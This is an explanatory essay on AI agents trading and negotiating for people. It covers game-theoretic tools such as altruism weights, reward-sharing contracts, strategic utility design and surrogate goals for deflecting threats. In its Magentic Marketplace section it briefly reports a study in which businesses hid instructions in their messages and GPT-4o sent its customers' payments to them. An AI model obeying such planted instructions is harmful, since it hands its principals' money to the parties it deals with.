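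Such a price gap could not arise in a competitive equilibrium, where everyone pays the same price for the same thing and bargaining skill has no value. The bicycle, however, was a one-off item with few interested buyers. If its owner would accept $30 and the buyer would pay $70, any price in between leaves both better off, and changing the price within that range only transfers money between them. The price differences in Project Deal therefore mostly affect who gets the gains. The two extra deals, by contrast, may have created new gains.

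People represented by Haiku apparently didn't notice that they had done worse. Average fairness ratings were 4.06 for Haiku's deals and 4.05 for Opus's. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. Random rankings would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. The sample is too small to show that nobody noticed, but any awareness of the difference was weak.

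Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made little difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews. After accounting for that difference, the instruction had no statistically significant effect. Aggressive buyers did not pay significantly less. The agents did follow instructions about style, and one negotiated throughout as a down-on-his-luck cowboy.

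The participants were volunteers from an AI company spending the company's money, and the market was designed to be friendly. Random assignment makes the comparison between Opus and Haiku fairly convincing for this group, but the gap could be larger or smaller between two companies with more at stake.

### When agents misjudge what people want

One of the Project Deal agents bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agent had judged his taste well but didn't know he had no use for a second one.

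The same problem limited Project Swap, the later and more controlled book market, where the agents ranked only 61% of book pairs the same way their principals did.

Agents' mistakes about what people prefer limit a market even when the agents trade well. Suppose two people would both like to swap books, and each person's agent independently has a 61% chance of ranking the two books correctly. Both agents will recognise the good swap only 37% of the time. If both people would rather keep their own books, both agents will wrongly favour the swap 15% of the time.

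The first welfare theorem applies to the rankings that the agents act on, so a market can be Pareto efficient by those rankings even when the people the agents trade for would all prefer to trade their books back.

Anthropic then reran every Project Swap market dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in Project Deal, the model affected negotiation results more than the instructions did, so a person with a weaker model can't expect to make up the difference by writing a better prompt.

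### Choosing among many sellers

The agents in both experiments traded in small groups of colleagues. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulation that Gagan Bansal and colleagues built at Microsoft, is closer to a large online platform. Its 100 customer agents search for businesses that meet their needs, such as restaurants with particular dishes, while 300 business agents answer questions and make offers. The customers and businesses are synthetic, so the researchers know which choice would be best for each customer.

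The best models came close to the highest possible consumer welfare when the search tool showed them the right businesses. They did much worse in larger markets and with realistic search. All of them strongly favoured the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer.

Taking the first offer instead of comparing offers undermines competition. A business then gains by replying faster rather than by cutting its price or improving its service, and it can charge whatever the customer will accept. The theorem assumes that agents choose the best bundle they can afford, but these customers do not, even though their goals are clear.

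Some agents were also easy to manipulate. When businesses hid instructions in their messages, GPT-4o sent those businesses its customers' payments, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 resisted. The models in this study are now about a year old or more, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully.

### The case that agents make markets work better

Economists who expect large benefits from AI agents usually start from transaction costs, the costs of using a market. In 1937 Ronald Coase argued that these costs explain why firms exist, since it can be cheaper to employ someone than to negotiate a new contract for every task. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Coasean Singularity?* that these costs come from learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking that people keep to them, all of which agents could do very cheaply.

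Suppose a bicycle is worth $40 to its owner and $60 to a neighbour. Selling it would create a gain of $20. If each must spend $15 worth of time arranging the sale, they are better off not trading. If agents can arrange it for $1 each, the sale goes ahead and leaves a net gain of $18.

AI agents could replace human intermediaries such as estate agents, but Shahidi and colleagues think it may matter more that they make new transactions worthwhile. An agent can ask dozens of suppliers for quotes and keep trying after repeated failures. The researchers also expect agents to make it practical to use market rules that once required too much information from people.

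Project Deal gives this argument some support. Half the items sold for $12 or less, and few people would spend long haggling over so little. Afterwards, 46% of those asked said they would pay for such a service. But Anthropic did not run a market in which the employees traded without agents, so nobody knows how many of the 186 deals would have happened anyway.

Agents that save each user time and effort can also make a market worse for everyone. Shahidi and colleagues report that many firms now receive several times more job applications than in previous years because applying has become so easy. An applicant saves time by having an agent write the application, but the employer still has to sort through all the applications. Applicants don't pay for the employer's attention, so they overuse it, like the drivers on Pigou's narrow road. Help with writing can raise one person's chances of being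 hired, but when everybody has it, a well-written letter no longer shows that the applicant made an effort.

### The case that unequal agents shift the gains

Agents might also reduce an existing inequality in experience. Someone who buys a house once a decade usually faces professionals who deal in houses every day. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that an agent could give the occasional buyer the benefit of experience from millions of transactions.

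Whether this happens depends partly on how easily each side can explain what it wants. A person selling a house mainly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer may care about the commute, the schools, the light and dozens of other things. Shahidi and colleagues use this contrast to predict where people will adopt agents first. The contrast also suggests that, at least initially, sellers' agents will serve their principals better than buyers' agents will. The results of Project Swap are consistent with this, since the main problem there was that the agents didn't know enough about people's tastes.

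The larger concern is that richer people and firms will have better agents. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect a vast economy of agents, closely connected to the human one, to emerge without anyone designing it. They warn that it could worsen inequality and let failures among agents spread to the wider economy. They discuss auctions as a fairer way to divide resources among agents.

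The prices in Project Deal suggest how competition for better agents might work. Suppose that upgrading from Haiku to Opus cost $1 per deal and changed prices by the amounts Anthropic estimated. A seller who upgraded alone would gain a net $1.68, and a buyer who upgraded alone would gain a net $1.45. If both upgraded, the price would rise by only 23 cents, leaving the seller 77 cents and the buyer $1.23 worse off than if neither had upgraded. Looking only at prices, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the model provider receives both upgrade fees. However, Opus also completed more deals, so the upgrade is not entirely wasted.

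A more capable agent's advantage also depends on how the market sets prices. When two agents haggle over a bicycle, the better negotiator can take most of the gain. In an auction like Wellman's with many traders, everyone trades a given good at the same price, so a weaker agent can't be talked into paying more than others. It may still misjudge what its principal wants and bid for the wrong things.

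## Giving agents a stake in each other's payoffs

Tolls and auctions change what an agent's choices cost, but not its utility function. A designer who builds the agents can also change their utility functions so that each agent gains when the others do well.

Suppose each TCP user maximises their own payoff plus w times the colleague's. The table shows one user's utility for each pair of choices.

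| | Colleague: C | Colleague: D |
|---|---|---|
| **User: C** | −1 − w | −4 |
| **User: D** | −4w | −3 − 3w |

Choosing C adds 1 millisecond to the user's own delay and cuts the colleague's by 3, so C is better by 3w − 1 whatever the colleague does, and strictly dominant when w exceeds 1/3. A user who cares 40% as much about the colleague's delay as about their own will therefore install the correct version without any agreement or threat.

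Setting w to 1 gives the common-payoff version of the game described earlier, and setting it to −1 gives the zero-sum version. D is dominant for every w below 1/3, whether the user is mildly considerate, selfish or hostile.

This threshold assumes that both users' payoffs are on the same scale. Doubling all of the first user's payoffs would not change that user's own preferences, but the first user would now give up 2 by choosing C and provide 3 to the second user, so the first user would need a w above 2/3. The second user would give up 1 to provide 6, and would need a w above only 1/6. A designer must therefore decide how the two scales compare before choosing w.

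### How much concern a game requires

*Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) turns this idea into a measure. It adds λ times social welfare to every player's payoff. A game's selfishness level is the smallest λ at which some equilibrium without random choices maximizes social welfare.

In the TCP game, social welfare is highest at CC, where it is −2. If we add λ times social welfare to each user's payoff, a user gets −1 − 2λ by staying at CC and −4λ by switching to D, so CC is an equilibrium when λ is at least 1/2. This agrees with the earlier threshold because social welfare includes the user's own payoff. At λ = 1/2, the user's own payoff has a weight of 3/2 and the colleague's has a weight of 1/2, which is a third as much.

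For the public goods game with n players and multiplier k, the selfishness level is (1 − k/n)/(k − 1) when k is below n. With k = 2, it is 0.5 in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of 64. The price of anarchy is 2 in both cases, so it doesn't reflect the stronger temptation to free-ride in the larger group. Expressed as weights on the other players' payoffs, these selfishness levels are 1/3 and about 0.49. If a player instead expects each of the others to copy its choice with some probability, contributing becomes worthwhile at the same values of that probability, because the two calculations have the same form.

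Some games have an infinite selfishness level. In one of Apt and Schäfer's examples, players share a resource, and a player who takes a fraction x gets x(1 − S), where S is the total that everyone takes. Social welfare is S(1 − S), which is highest at S = ½. If a player then takes slightly more, their own payoff rises in proportion to the extra amount, but social welfare falls only in proportion to the square of that amount. So for any λ, a player can gain by taking a small enough extra amount.

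Even so, with two players, selfish play already achieves 89% of the highest possible welfare, and λ = 1 raises this to 98%. A finite selfishness level does not guarantee a good outcome, because it requires only one good equilibrium. The Stag Hunt, for example, has a selfishness level of zero, but both hunters may still go for the hare.

### Sharing rewards by contract

A selfish owner has no obvious reason to want an agent that cares about strangers. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to change the agents' incentives without changing what they want. Each agent commits in advance to keep a share s of its rewards and divide the rest equally among the others.

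Suppose each millisecond of delay costs a TCP user one cent, and each user agrees to pay a quarter of the other's costs. If the other user picks C, a user who picks C pays ¾ of their own cent and ¼ of the other's, or one cent in total. A user who picks D has no delay but pays a quarter of the other's four cents, which is also one cent. If the other user picks D, both choices cost three cents. Sharing slightly more than a quarter therefore makes C dominant. Willis and colleagues get the same limit for a Prisoner's Dilemma whose payoffs are those of the TCP game plus 4. They write it as s = ¾, where s is the share of their own payoff that each player keeps.

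Altruism changes how an agent ranks outcomes, while a transfer changes what it receives. Two completely selfish users would both gain by signing this contract, because it would cut their delays from 3 milliseconds to 1. Willis and colleagues contrast their method with an earlier proposal in which agents buy and sell shares of each other's future rewards, and so must agree on what a share is worth. In their own method, an agent gives shares away because a partner with a stake in its success will treat it better.

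Sharing equally with everyone can make players give away more of their rewards than cooperation requires. For example, suppose ten players stand in a circle, and each can give up 1 to provide 3 to the next player. If they share equally with everyone, each can keep at most 25% of its rewards before providing the benefit stops being in its interest. If each shares only with the player whose choice affects it, that limit rises to 75%.

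The contracts have to be binding, and the agents need a currency that they value equally. They also need a reason to sign. In Chicken, a player who is confident that the other will cooperate can expect 4 by defecting, but only 3 under a contract that makes both cooperate. When one player's rewards are three times the other's, a contract that restores cooperation can also leave both with the same amount, which the player with the larger rewards may think unfair.

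### Envy and guilt

An agent's concern for others can also depend on who is ahead. In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a utility function for people who dislike inequality. If r_i is player i's own reward and there are N players,

U_i = r_i − (α_i/(N − 1)) Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − (β_i/(N − 1)) Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0),

where both sums run over the other players j. The parameter α_i measures how much the player dislikes being behind, loosely called envy, and β_i how much the player dislikes being ahead, or guilt.

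When both TCP users play C, their delays are equal and each gets −1. A user who switches to D has 4 milliseconds less delay than the colleague and gets −4β, so CC is an equilibrium if β is at least ¼. But C gives −4 − 4α against a colleague who plays D, while D gives −3, so DD remains an equilibrium however strong the envy and guilt are. Enough guilt therefore turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, in which each user cooperates only if they expect the other to.

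*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) built this formula into agents that learned by trial and error. The agents played two video games in groups of five, earning one point per apple. In Cleanup, apples stop growing unless somebody leaves the orchard to remove waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch never recovers once the agents strip it bare. Agents could also give up 1 point to make another agent lose 50.

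Ordinary learning agents did not cooperate in either game. Groups in which all five agents felt guilt did much better in Cleanup, with two of them regularly doing the cleaning. Envy did not help there, but in Harvest a single envious agent in a group of five was enough to help, because it fined the agents that took too much. The fines wasted a large part of what the group gained.

The penalties for inequality stopped helping when Hughes and colleagues delayed them. Overharvesting leaves the group with fewer apples only much later, so learning agents have trouble connecting the two. But an agent that takes too much gets ahead of the others immediately, so without a delay, the penalty arrives while the agent can still link it to overharvesting.

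Hughes and colleagues argue that giving every agent the group's total reward works badly for learning agents, because each one gets credit for others' work and can learn to be lazy.

### Mixing selfish and generous agents

Psychologists use the term social value orientation for how much weight a person gives to other people's outcomes relative to their own. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, represented it as an angle. If an agent receives r and the other agents receive r̄ on average, the current angle is θ = arctan(r̄/r). An agent with a target angle θ* maximises

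r − m|θ* − θ|,

where m sets how much the target matters. A target of 0° means wanting all the reward for oneself, 45° means wanting an equal split, and 90° means wanting everything to go to others.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents on Cleanup and a version of Harvest, with the agents playing in random groups of five. In some populations all the agents had the same target, and in others the targets varied around an average. The table shows the group's total reward and a measure of equality, which is 1 when all agents receive the same amount and 0 when one agent receives everything.

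| Targets | Harvest: total | Harvest: equality | Cleanup: total | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Populations of pure altruists had high total rewards, but the rewards were very unequal. Some agents still had to eat the apples for the group to earn any reward, and a few specialised in this while most worked for the group. In Cleanup, populations that wanted equal splits did almost as badly as the selfish ones, possibly because rewards are also equal when every agent earns almost nothing.

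The mixed populations avoided the worst of this inequality and, in Cleanup, also had the highest total. But McKee and colleagues did not train a population with every agent's target at 75°, so the benefit may come from a high but not extreme average as well as from variety. A follow-up paper, *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues, 2023), found that mixed targets produced varied behaviour in several kinds of dilemma. Agents trained to respond to that variety sometimes coped better with unfamiliar partners.

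### Prosocial language models

Those agents began with no social habits, whereas language models learn many from human text and later training. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o play games that other researchers had run with people. In Prisoner's Dilemmas where one player moves first, GPT-4o cooperated 97% of the time as first mover, compared with 30% for people.

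Lu and colleagues fitted a version of the Fehr–Schmidt formula to these choices. GPT-4o's guilt parameter was 0.61, far above the ¼ needed for mutual cooperation in the TCP game, and its envy parameter was 0.04. The human estimates were 0.24 for guilt and 0.16 for envy. But GPT-4o's choices hardly changed when the payoffs did, so it may simply have been following a rule to cooperate. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini almost never cooperated in the same dilemmas.

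The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o on choices they had calculated from explicit utility functions. One version was selfish. The other, "Kantian" version put a weight κ on the payoff it would get if the other player used the same strategy, and 1 − κ on the payoff it expected. In the TCP game, a Kantian user gains 2κ from choosing C, because the delay is 2 milliseconds shorter when both users cooperate than when both defect. It loses 1 − κ, because C adds 1 millisecond to its own delay. C is therefore dominant when κ is above 1/3.

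Lu and colleagues tested both versions as sellers in a market with two firms. When the prompt encouraged collusion, the Kantian model charged less than the selfish one, and both charged less than the original GPT-4o. When the prompt encouraged competition, the selfish model charged the one-round equilibrium price and the Kantian model charged well below it. The Kantian utility function does not explain these low prices, because a seller who asked what would happen if both firms charged the same price would choose the monopoly price, which is best for both. The fine-tuned model may have learned a broader idea of decency that includes customers.

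Prompting is an easier way to make a model more or less generous. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) prompted eight models with the social value orientations of real people and had them play the Centipede Game. Two players take turns, and a pot that starts at 40 units grows by 40 each turn. On their turn, a player can either pass or end the game by taking 75% of the pot and leaving the other player 25%.

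If the first player expects the other to take the pot next turn, passing lowers the first player's payoff by 10 units and raises the other's by 50, so it is worthwhile if w exceeds 1/5. By the fifth turn, w must exceed about 0.69. The models roughly followed this pattern. Those with more generous profiles passed more often, and most models became more likely to take the pot as the game went on.

The profiles made the models' play up to 70% closer to people's. But in one version of the game, a program that chose at random still played more like people than six of the eight models did. When Saponara and colleagues measured the models' own orientations, the results depended on the prompt and the order of the options. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) found more stability in a different simulation, where some models were consistently egoistic and others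 consistently altruistic across several prompts.

Further training can remove a model's tendency to cooperate. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open models to maximise their own rewards in three repeated games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. The models tended to cooperate before this training, but their average rewards then fell to the level of greedy play in all three games. A developer who trains an agent only on its own negotiating results could therefore make it selfish without intending to.

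### Exploitation and competition

A TCP user with w = ½ will play C even against a selfish colleague, who then has no delay while the user waits 4 milliseconds. C is the right choice by the user's own utility function, because it gives −4 and D would give −4.5. If the user is a program acting for someone else, that person may disagree that C is the right choice.

Several studies found such exploitation in practice. In Hughes and colleagues' study, guilt worked only when nearly every agent had it, because selfish agents exploited the guilty ones. Piche and colleagues found that agents trained to be greedy could exploit GPT-OSS-120B, which was too cooperative. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites earlier studies in which ethical constraints encouraged cooperation but could make models easier to exploit.

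Competition makes this worse if people copy whichever agents earn most. When TCP users meet at random, a selfish user has 1 millisecond less delay on average than a considerate one, whatever the mix of the population. Selfish instructions spread through the large groups of language-model strategies described earlier for a similar reason. Considerate users can still do better than selfish ones if they tend to meet each other. Their chance of meeting a considerate colleague must exceed a selfish user's chance by more than 1/3, because each such meeting saves 3 milliseconds and being considerate adds 1.

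Selfish agents can also harm each other. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) describes a simulation of survival and reproduction in which a selfish language-model agent attacked another selfish agent because it saw the other as a rival. Selfish agents therefore faced groups of cooperators alone. But these agents were prompted to value their own survival and reproductive success, and an agent told to get a good price on a bicycle may not treat its peers this way.

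Generosity can fail even when no agents are selfish. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) found that language-model agents told to be altruistic sometimes took so little from a shared resource that they starved.

### Good intentions without coordination

Agents that care about each other still need a way to choose among several good outcomes. If the couple in Battle of the Sexes each value the other's payoff as much as their own, seeing either film together is worth 3 to each of them. They no longer disagree, but neither has a reason to pick one film over the other. If each picks at random, they meet half the time and average 0.75 each, counting only their own payoffs, which is slightly better than the 0.67 they get in the random equilibrium when both are selfish.

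Complete selflessness can be worse. If a husband and wife each want only the other to be happy, she may go to his favourite film while he goes to hers. McKee and colleagues quote the psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut, who observed in 1978 that when one person acts for the other's benefit, the other often does better by looking after their own interests than by doing the same.

Willis and colleagues give an example with three players in which the total reward is highest when exactly two cooperate. They compare it to paying taxes when the government would waste any extra revenue. If each player keeps 60% of its rewards and shares the rest equally, there are three equilibria, each with a different player defecting, so the players still have to decide who defects. The players could instead agree on the defector in advance and write an unequal contract that makes each player's assigned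 role its dominant strategy, but they would then keep only 3/11 of their own rewards.

### Knowing what others receive

An agent can put weight on another's payoff only if it has some idea what that payoff is. Hughes and colleagues let every agent see the others' recent rewards, but acknowledge that the group's reward may be private in realistic settings. An agent dealing with another company's agent would usually have to guess the other's payoff.

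A higher w leaves more room for error in estimating how much the other agent benefits. A TCP user with w = 0.4 will choose C only if they think it saves their colleague more than 2.5 milliseconds. The actual saving is 3 milliseconds, and with w = 0.5 any estimate above 2 is enough. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) treats language-model agents as combining their own payoff with estimates of the others' payoffs. In its model, similar agents tend towards maximising their total payoff over many rounds, while very different agents do not reach the best total.

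The colleague might also exaggerate how much a delay hurts. An agent that acts on such reports gives others a reason to lie, and a larger w increases what they gain by lying.

### Conditional concern

Agents can defend themselves against exploitation by caring only about agents that cooperate. Suppose a TCP user applies w = ½ to a colleague who cooperated in the last round and w = 0 to one who defected. The first weight makes C dominant and the second makes D dominant, so a user who begins by cooperating will play tit-for-tat. A selfish colleague can exploit this user only once, but an accidental defection between two such users can set off repeated retaliation, as it does in tit-for-tat.

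Guilt is conditional in a different way, because it applies only when the agent is ahead. It protects an agent against a colleague who always defects, but two agents who distrust each other can remain at DD. An unconditional w above 1/3 rules out DD but leaves the agent open to exploitation.

Piche and colleagues trained language models with Advantage Alignment, which continuously adjusts the weight an agent gives to the other player's results. In ordinary training, an action earns credit for how much better than expected it turned out for the agent. Advantage Alignment adds the same measure for the other player, multiplied by a weight that depends on the agent's own recent results. The weight is positive when the agent has been doing better than expected, so it learns to help the other player, and negative when it has been doing worse, so it learns to punish them.

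This is a form of opponent shaping derived from the agent's own long-term reward, although it looks like concern for the other player. The trained models cooperated with cooperative partners and punished greedy ones. When Piche and colleagues froze one of these models and trained a greedy learner against it, the learner could not exploit it.

The method also needs the other player's rewards only during training, since the finished model acts only on what it can observe. Piche and colleagues could supply those rewards because they trained each model against current and earlier versions of itself. An agent from another company may not respond to help and punishment the way those copies did.

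## Choosing an agent's utility function for strategic advantage

Rival principals each choose only their own agent's goals. A principal can sometimes do better with an agent whose utility function differs from its own, because other agents respond to what they think an agent wants. Thomas Schelling recognised in 1960 that committing to such an agent can be valuable, and John Vickers (1985) applied the idea to owners who hire managers.

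### A bonus for selling too much

Suppose two firms sell the same product, and each has an agent that decides how much to produce. If they produce q₁ and q₂, the price exceeds the cost of a unit by 60 − q₁ − q₂, so the first firm's profit is

q₁(60 − q₁ − q₂).

An agent that maximises this profit produces (60 − q₂)/2. If both agents do so, each produces 20 units and earns 20 per unit, for a profit of 400.

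Now suppose the first principal makes its agent add 15 to its utility for each unit sold, on top of profit. The agent then produces (75 − q₂)/2. The second agent still maximises profit, but it expects the first to produce more, so it produces less. In equilibrium, they produce 30 and 15 units. Each unit earns 15 in profit, so the first firm makes 450 and the second 225.

The second principal can do the same. When both bonuses are 12, each is the best response to the other. Each firm then produces 24 and earns 288. The table shows the profits if each principal chooses between no bonus and a bonus of 12.

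| | Second firm: no bonus | Second firm: bonus |
|---|---|---|
| **First firm: no bonus** | 400, 400 | 256, 448 |
| **First firm: bonus** | 448, 256 | 288, 288 |

The principals therefore face a Prisoner's Dilemma before their agents produce anything. Customers benefit because total output rises from 40 to 48 and the price falls by 8.

*Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) derives this result for owners who reward managers for a mix of profit and sales revenue. It also shows that the distortion disappears as the number of firms grows. In the example above, the equilibrium bonus would be about 5.3 with 10 firms and 0.6 with 100.

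A hostile agent can have the same effect as a bonus. An agent that maximises its own firm's profit minus the other's will produce 30 whatever the other does, which earns its firm 450 against a profit-maximising agent. A principal can therefore gain from using a hostile agent even if it has no ill will towards its rival. But two such agents would produce 60 between them, which would bring the price down to cost, so neither firm would make a profit.

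### Why the other side must know the agent's goal

The bonus raises the firm's profit only because the other agent reacts to it. If the first principal keeps the bonus of 15 secret, the other agent still produces 20. The first agent then produces 27.5, and its firm earns about 344, less than the 400 it would have earned without a bonus.

Announcing a bonus is not enough either. If the other agent believes the announcement and produces 15, the first principal does best by secretly cancelling the bonus. Its own agent then produces 22.5 and makes 506. So the other agent has good reason to doubt the announcement, just as an auctioneer has reason to doubt what bidders say about their preferences.

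Fershtman and Judd assume that managers know each other's contracts. They argue that firms rarely change these contracts, so managers would learn about them from experience. This is less plausible for LLM agents, because a principal can change a private prompt between deals. But a company could publish its agent's code and instructions, which is hard to do with a manager's motives.

Evidence is mixed on how much a principal's instructions matter. Telling agents to bargain aggressively made little difference in Project Deal, but *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) cites an experiment by Imas and colleagues (2025) in which the results of delegated bargaining still varied substantially between principals.

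The result also depends on the agent having discretion. If each owner could order their agent to produce 20, neither could gain by offering a bonus, because the other firm's output would not change. Fershtman and Judd argue that owners need agents who can adapt because they don't know in advance what demand or costs will be. An agent that adapts to the market will also adapt to a more aggressive competitor.

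### Why price competition reverses the advice

When firms set output, a profit-maximising agent responds to a competitor's higher output by producing less. If firms set prices instead, it responds to a competitor's price cut by cutting its own price. Principals then want agents that are less aggressive than the principals themselves.

Suppose two firms sell similar but not identical products. If they charge p₁ and p₂ above cost, the first sells 33 − p₁ + p₂/2 units and the second sells 33 − p₂ + p₁/2. Profit-maximising agents both charge 22 above cost, and each firm makes a profit of 484. If each principal instead penalises its agent by 3 for every unit sold, both agents charge 24 above cost and each firm makes 504. These penalties are best responses to each other, so neither principal would gain by removing its own.

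Both firms gain at their customers' expense, without any agreement between them. Fershtman and Judd note that rewarding a manager for a competitor's profits might be illegal because it helps firms collude. A contract that penalizes the manager for sales can raise prices without mentioning the competitor.

In this price game, the hostile agent that earned its principal an extra 50 in the quantity game would charge 16.5 against a profit-maximising competitor and make about 442 instead of 484. A principal therefore needs to know whether its agent will compete on price or quantity before choosing the agent's utility function.

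### Bargaining and the reward for threats

Principals also use agents to negotiate. In 1950 John Nash proposed a solution for two players who can reach any of several agreements, and who get d₁ and d₂ if they fail to agree. The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are the players' utilities and neither gets less than its disagreement payoff. This is the highest-product standard described earlier, with each player's gain measured from the disagreement point. Nash proved that no other rule satisfies four conditions: the result is Pareto efficient, it treats identical players identically, it doesn't depend on the utility scales, and removing agreements that the players would not have chosen makes no difference.

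Suppose two players are dividing $100 and each one's utility is the money it gets. The solution gives the first player

50 + (d₁ − d₂)/2.

If both would get nothing without an agreement, they split the money equally. If the first player instead commits to an action that, should talks fail, will cost it $10 and the other player $40, the disagreement point becomes (−10, −40). The first player then gets $65, which is $15 more than under the equal split, without having to carry out the threat. In this example, a threat increases the threatener's share whenever carrying it out would hurt the other player more than the threatener.

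In 1953 Nash extended the model by letting both players commit to threats before bargaining. When the players are dividing money, as here, each player's share depends only on the difference between d₁ and d₂, so choosing threats is a zero-sum game, although the bargaining that follows is not.

The second principal could respond by building an agent that doesn't mind the $40 loss. The agent's disagreement payoff is then 0, and the solution gives it $55 and the threatener $45. But the principal still minds the loss, and the threatener may carry out the threat if it doesn't notice what the agent wants or has already committed to it.

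In Nash's model the players always reach an agreement, but real commitments can clash. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AIs, gives an example in its 2026 research agenda. Before two AIs can check what the other has done, each commits a successor to demanding 60% of a resource. Either commitment might have worked alone, but together they lead to conflict.

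### Surrogate goals

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann (2017) proposed giving an agent an additional goal that its principal does not care about, so that threats do less damage. Ideally, anyone who wants to threaten the agent will then target this surrogate goal.

Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless his agent withdraws from a market. Bob can make his agent dislike Alice burning $100 of her own money as much as it dislikes the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, which would cost her the same and be just as likely to work. If the agent refuses and she carries out this threat, Bob loses nothing.

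Suppose withdrawing would cost Bob $500, the advertisements would cost him $1,000, and his agent gives in to 60% of such threats. If Alice always carries out a threat that fails, an ordinary threat costs Bob $700 on average (0.6 × 500 + 0.4 × 1,000). A threat against the surrogate goal costs him $300 on average (0.6 × 500), and Alice does equally well either way.

Because Alice is indifferent, she might still choose the advertisements. To give her a reason to switch, Bob could make his agent slightly more willing to give in to the surrogate threat. He could also make it less willing to give in to the original threat, but this is riskier because Alice might not know about the surrogate goal or might ignore it.

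An agent that refuses every threat would also discourage Alice, but it would take away her bargaining power, so she might try to commit first. A surrogate goal leaves her bargaining power unchanged. Bob also doesn't have to work out how strong her position is, as he would to pay her to leave him alone.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is one example of a safe Pareto improvement. Oesterheld and Conitzer developed this idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021) for principals who don't know how their agents will play. A change to the agents' instructions is a safe Pareto improvement if it is certain to leave every principal at least as well off as under the original instructions. The principals don't need to estimate the probability of each outcome.

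In the main example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil. Each appoints a representative, who can demand the desert or give it up. Sending an army is always better than not sending one, so both representatives will send one. If both also demand the desert, there is a war. The countries can instead agree to send only their leaders and tell their representatives to treat a clash between leaders as being as bad as war.

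| Who demands the desert | Countries' payoffs with armies | Representatives' payoffs without armies | Countries' payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| First only | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Second only | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same payoffs in the second and third columns, so they should make the same choices. Whenever they would have caused a war, they now cause a harmless clash worth 1 to each country. If they play the symmetric equilibrium, each demands the desert a quarter of the time and both do so one time in 16, so each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. But the countries would gain under any pattern of play that included some risk of war, and no pattern would leave either of them worse off.

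This argument assumes that representatives never choose a strictly dominated action and that removing such actions wouldn't change their choices. It also assumes that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that this second assumption can fail when labels or context matter, as they do for focal points. For example, a representative might be bolder if the other side had no army, even if its instructions say that a clash is just as bad.

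The approach is most useful when the principals disagree about what would happen without an agreement. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses the game of Chicken as an example. Each player gets −9 if both dare and 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. A coin flip to decide who dares is worth 3 to each player, but a player who is sure that the other will swerve expects 5 from daring and will refuse the coin flip.

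Sauerberg and Oesterheld give the second player another option, to concede, which yields 8 for the first player and 0 for the second. The second player would never choose this without compensation, because swerving is always better. But the players can agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on paper and let the answers determine what they do:

- If both write "dare", they randomise, with a 5/12 chance that both really dare and a 7/12 chance that both swerve. Each gets −2 on average.
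- If only one writes "dare", the second player concedes and the first makes a payment that leaves the darer with 5 and the other with 3.
- If both write "swerve", the second player concedes and the first pays 4, so each gets 4.

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players have the same reasons to write "dare" as they originally had to dare. A player who is sure of winning still expects 5, but loses less if wrong. In tests on randomly generated games, allowing payments made safe improvements substantially more common and larger than they were under earlier methods.

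### Surrogate goals in language models

In April 2026, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, reported the first experiments on giving language models a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat by the same party to burn its own money. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. The researchers tried four methods:

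- A single prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- A three-step procedure used separate prompts to detect a surrogate threat, rewrite it as an ordinary threat, and respond to the rewritten version.
- A variant of this procedure used a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.
- End-to-end fine-tuning trained a model to respond to surrogate threats as it would to ordinary ones.

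The three steps are separate so that the model receives only an ordinary threat in the last step. If it could identify the threat as a surrogate, it could also infer that no real harm would follow, and might be less likely to give in.

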